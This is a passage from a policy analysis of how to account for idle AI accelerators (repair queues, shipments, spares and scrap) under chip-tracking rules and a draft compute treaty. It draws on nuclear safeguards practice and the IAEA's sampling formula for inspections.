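In mid-November 2026 negotiators were still working on the defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

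Scher and colleagues' draft treaty covers idle chips more fully. Governments would register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, including serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Chips in the same place count as a group, so a storeroom of unconnected spares would seem to qualify. International monitors would also track new chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared facility, including while they are in transit or waiting for power.

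### Counting rules for the pools

An owner could declare an allowance for each pool before the count, as PFPF's designers did when they assumed 1.5 kilograms per glovebox. The allowance should be based on how many units enter the pool and how long they stay. In the hypothetical fleet, 50,000 repairs a year at 45 days each would produce an average queue of about 6,200 units. If units fail independently and travel one at a time, chance would rarely change the queue by more than a few hundred, so a queue of 7,000 would need an explanation. The transit allowance would have to permit much more variation, because a single consignment can hold 1,000 accelerators.

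Exceeding an allowance also needs to have a consequence. At PFPF, production continued for years after the holdup exceeded the designers' total, and PNC agreed to shut the plant down only after the dispute became public. An owner who exceeds an allowance for chips could lose the right to receive new shipments until the pool shrinks or someone explains the excess.

The second rule would limit how long an accelerator can stay in a pool before it counts as missing. The nearest equivalent at Tokai was the twice-yearly cleaning, which brought powder back into the count but could not reach all of it. A time limit would be easier to apply to accelerators than to powder because each accelerator can have its own recorded date of entry.

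In the earlier example, 100 accelerators enter the pool each day, and one of each day's 100 is forgotten for two years. A 90-day limit would cut the pool's recorded size from about 1,720 to 1,080 and put the other 640 on a list of missing units that somebody has to look for.

"Missing" would be an accounting status that implies no wrongdoing. If a unit turned up, the owner could add it back to the accounts, as Tokai's operator did with 11.8 kilograms of plutonium in 2004. Under Huizenga's amendment, the Commerce Department could make a related rule requiring a report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a prohibited destination. The rule would first allow a reasonable time to fix the problem, and the department would decide how long that is.

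For accelerators in transit, both sender and receiver could confirm each serial number. Tokai's accounts recorded the difference between senders' and receivers' figures, which was 0.4 kilograms for fuel fabrication in 2004. The IAEA also matches shipments with receipts and sends governments the results twice a year. Measurement error can make the two figures for a plutonium shipment differ, but a receiver of accelerators should find every serial number that was sent.

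Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and approval for any transfer. For international transfers, both governments would also have to coordinate routing, custody and receipt with the treaty's technical body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded holder responsible if a chip goes missing. Senders would then have good reason to insist on a receipt, and couriers and repair depots would have good reason to check what they sign for.

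Having both parties to a transfer confirm it fails if they collude, as US prosecutors allege insiders at Super Micro and a buyer did. A third record makes collusion harder. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that inspectors compare a global registry with customs and shipping documents, factory logs and users' purchase records. Avellar and Grunewald propose similar checks on carriers' tracking data and warehouse receipts, but consider documents weak evidence on their own because people can forge them.

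Scrapped accelerator boards need proof of destruction, because they normally leave the site and a repair workshop can return them to service. The comparable step at Tokai was the operator's transfer of 9.4 kilograms of plutonium to retained waste in 2004, though that plutonium stayed on the site and under safeguards.

Scher and colleagues address this by treating broken and surplus chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction. They would also ban the salvage or resale of parts without permission. This removes most of the benefit of declaring a working accelerator broken, since it would still be counted. But chips can still disappear on the way to the shredder. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* raises this risk for any site that destroys chips, and suggests a compulsory storage period so that they are obsolete or unusable before they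 are destroyed. The stored chips would form another idle pool that somebody would have to guard.

Finally, the owner could halt movements during the count, as PFPF stopped its machines for a physical inventory. Without a halt, staff could show inspectors the same accelerator at two sites, or miss one that moved between them. The owner could not stop shipments already on the way, so it would list their serial numbers at a fixed hour and the receivers would confirm them on arrival. In a fleet of one million with 50,000 failures a year, about 137 accelerators fail each day. A two-day halt would leave about 270 failed accelerators waiting for a replacement, or 0.03 percent of the fleet.

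### Checking a sample of the spares

Inspectors can check a storeroom without opening every box. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes inspections in which they pick serial numbers at random from the list for a data centre or storage site, and the operator has to produce those chips. The equivalent step at PFPF was to give each glovebox a sample number and include it in the monthly checks, as Menlove and colleagues had suggested.

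The IAEA has a formula for the number of checks, n:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items on the list, D is the number missing and β is the accepted chance of overlooking all of them. Suppose an owner declares 20,000 spares, 200 of them are absent and inspectors want a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. Then β is 0.05, and:

n = 20,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/200)) ≈ 298

Each randomly chosen spare has a 99 percent chance of being present, so the chance that all 300 are present is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent.

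The size of the pool hardly matters if the missing share is the same. For a repair queue of 6,200 with 62 units absent, the formula gives 293 checks. The number of missing units that inspectors want to detect matters far more. Nuclear safeguards have a figure for this, the significant quantity of 8 kilograms, but accelerators have no agreed equivalent. One candidate is the limit in the draft treaty, which would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. The table assumes that all 20,000 spares are H100s and uses Scher and colleagues' estimate of computing speed:

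| Spares missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Time for the missing spares to reach the treaty's training limit |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3,232 | About 2 years |
| 200 | 298 | About 2 months |
| 2,000 | 30 | About 6 days |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that random audits would probably be enough because a frontier training run needs so many chips. The table supports this for large diversions but less so for small ones, since inspectors would have to check about a sixth of the storeroom to have a good chance of noticing that 17 spares were missing.

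These figures hold only if inspectors recognise a gap when they reach it. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that non-working replicas replaced real servers. If replicas filled the 200 empty places and inspectors spotted a replica only one time in ten, they would need about 3,000 checks instead of 298. If they never spotted one, no sample would be large enough. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to test whether equipment works and to examine labels for tampering.

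Inspectors would also have to open some of the servers. The IAEA distinguishes a gross defect, where all or most of the declared material is missing, from a partial defect, where some of it remains. A replica server is a gross defect, while a real server with seven accelerators instead of eight is a partial defect. An inspector who reads only the front label will miss the absent accelerator.

### Cost, secrecy and delays to repairs

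Owners and governments will object to the work and expense. At 15 minutes each, 298 checks would take one person about 75 hours, or two weeks, excluding travel. That is far less work than PFPF's clean-out, but a government would have to repeat it for many owners. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports and let accredited private auditors do some of the work, though the United States does not yet have a system for accrediting them. They estimate that location checks would cost under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Return requests would need secure storage and trained staff at diplomatic posts, so they suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

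They also argue that return requests would barely disrupt data centres, which already swap out faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a fleet of one million would need 4,500 replacements a year, and 300 return requests would add about 7 percent.

This rate counts replacements, so it is a better guide to the repair queue than a failure rate. At 45 days per repair, it implies a queue of about 550, compared with 6,200 at the assumed 5 percent. But it comes from one site, and a fleet under heavier use could need more repairs.

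Trade secrecy is a more serious objection, because a list of serial numbers and locations would show a competitor how much computing power a company has and where. Confidential filing would help. US export filings already list shipments, and the government does not publish them. An owner could also give inspectors an encrypted list before the count and unlock only the entries the inspectors pick. The owner could not change the list afterwards, and inspectors would see a few hundred entries instead of 20,000. But they could not check whether two owners had listed the same accelerator, and that check is one of the main reasons to have a registry.

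The draft treaty's 14-day notice rule could slow repairs. If it delayed a faulty accelerator on the way to the depot and again on the way back, the average absence would rise from 45 days to 73. At 50,000 repairs a year, the number away for repair would grow from 6,200 to 10,000, enlarging the pool the rule was meant to control. The draft's exception for safety or security emergencies would not cover routine repairs. Owners could avoid most of the delay by giving advance notice of regular courier runs and adding the serial numbers on the day, if the treaty's technical body allowed it.

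Short deadlines for return requests would cause a different problem, because some accelerators could miss them for innocent reasons. About 3 percent of the hypothetical fleet is in transit or in repair at any time, so roughly nine of every 300 randomly chosen accelerators could miss a 48-hour deadline, and a courier or depot would have to vouch for each of them. For accelerators taken out of working servers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the government lend replacements from its own reserve, which would be another spare pool to count.
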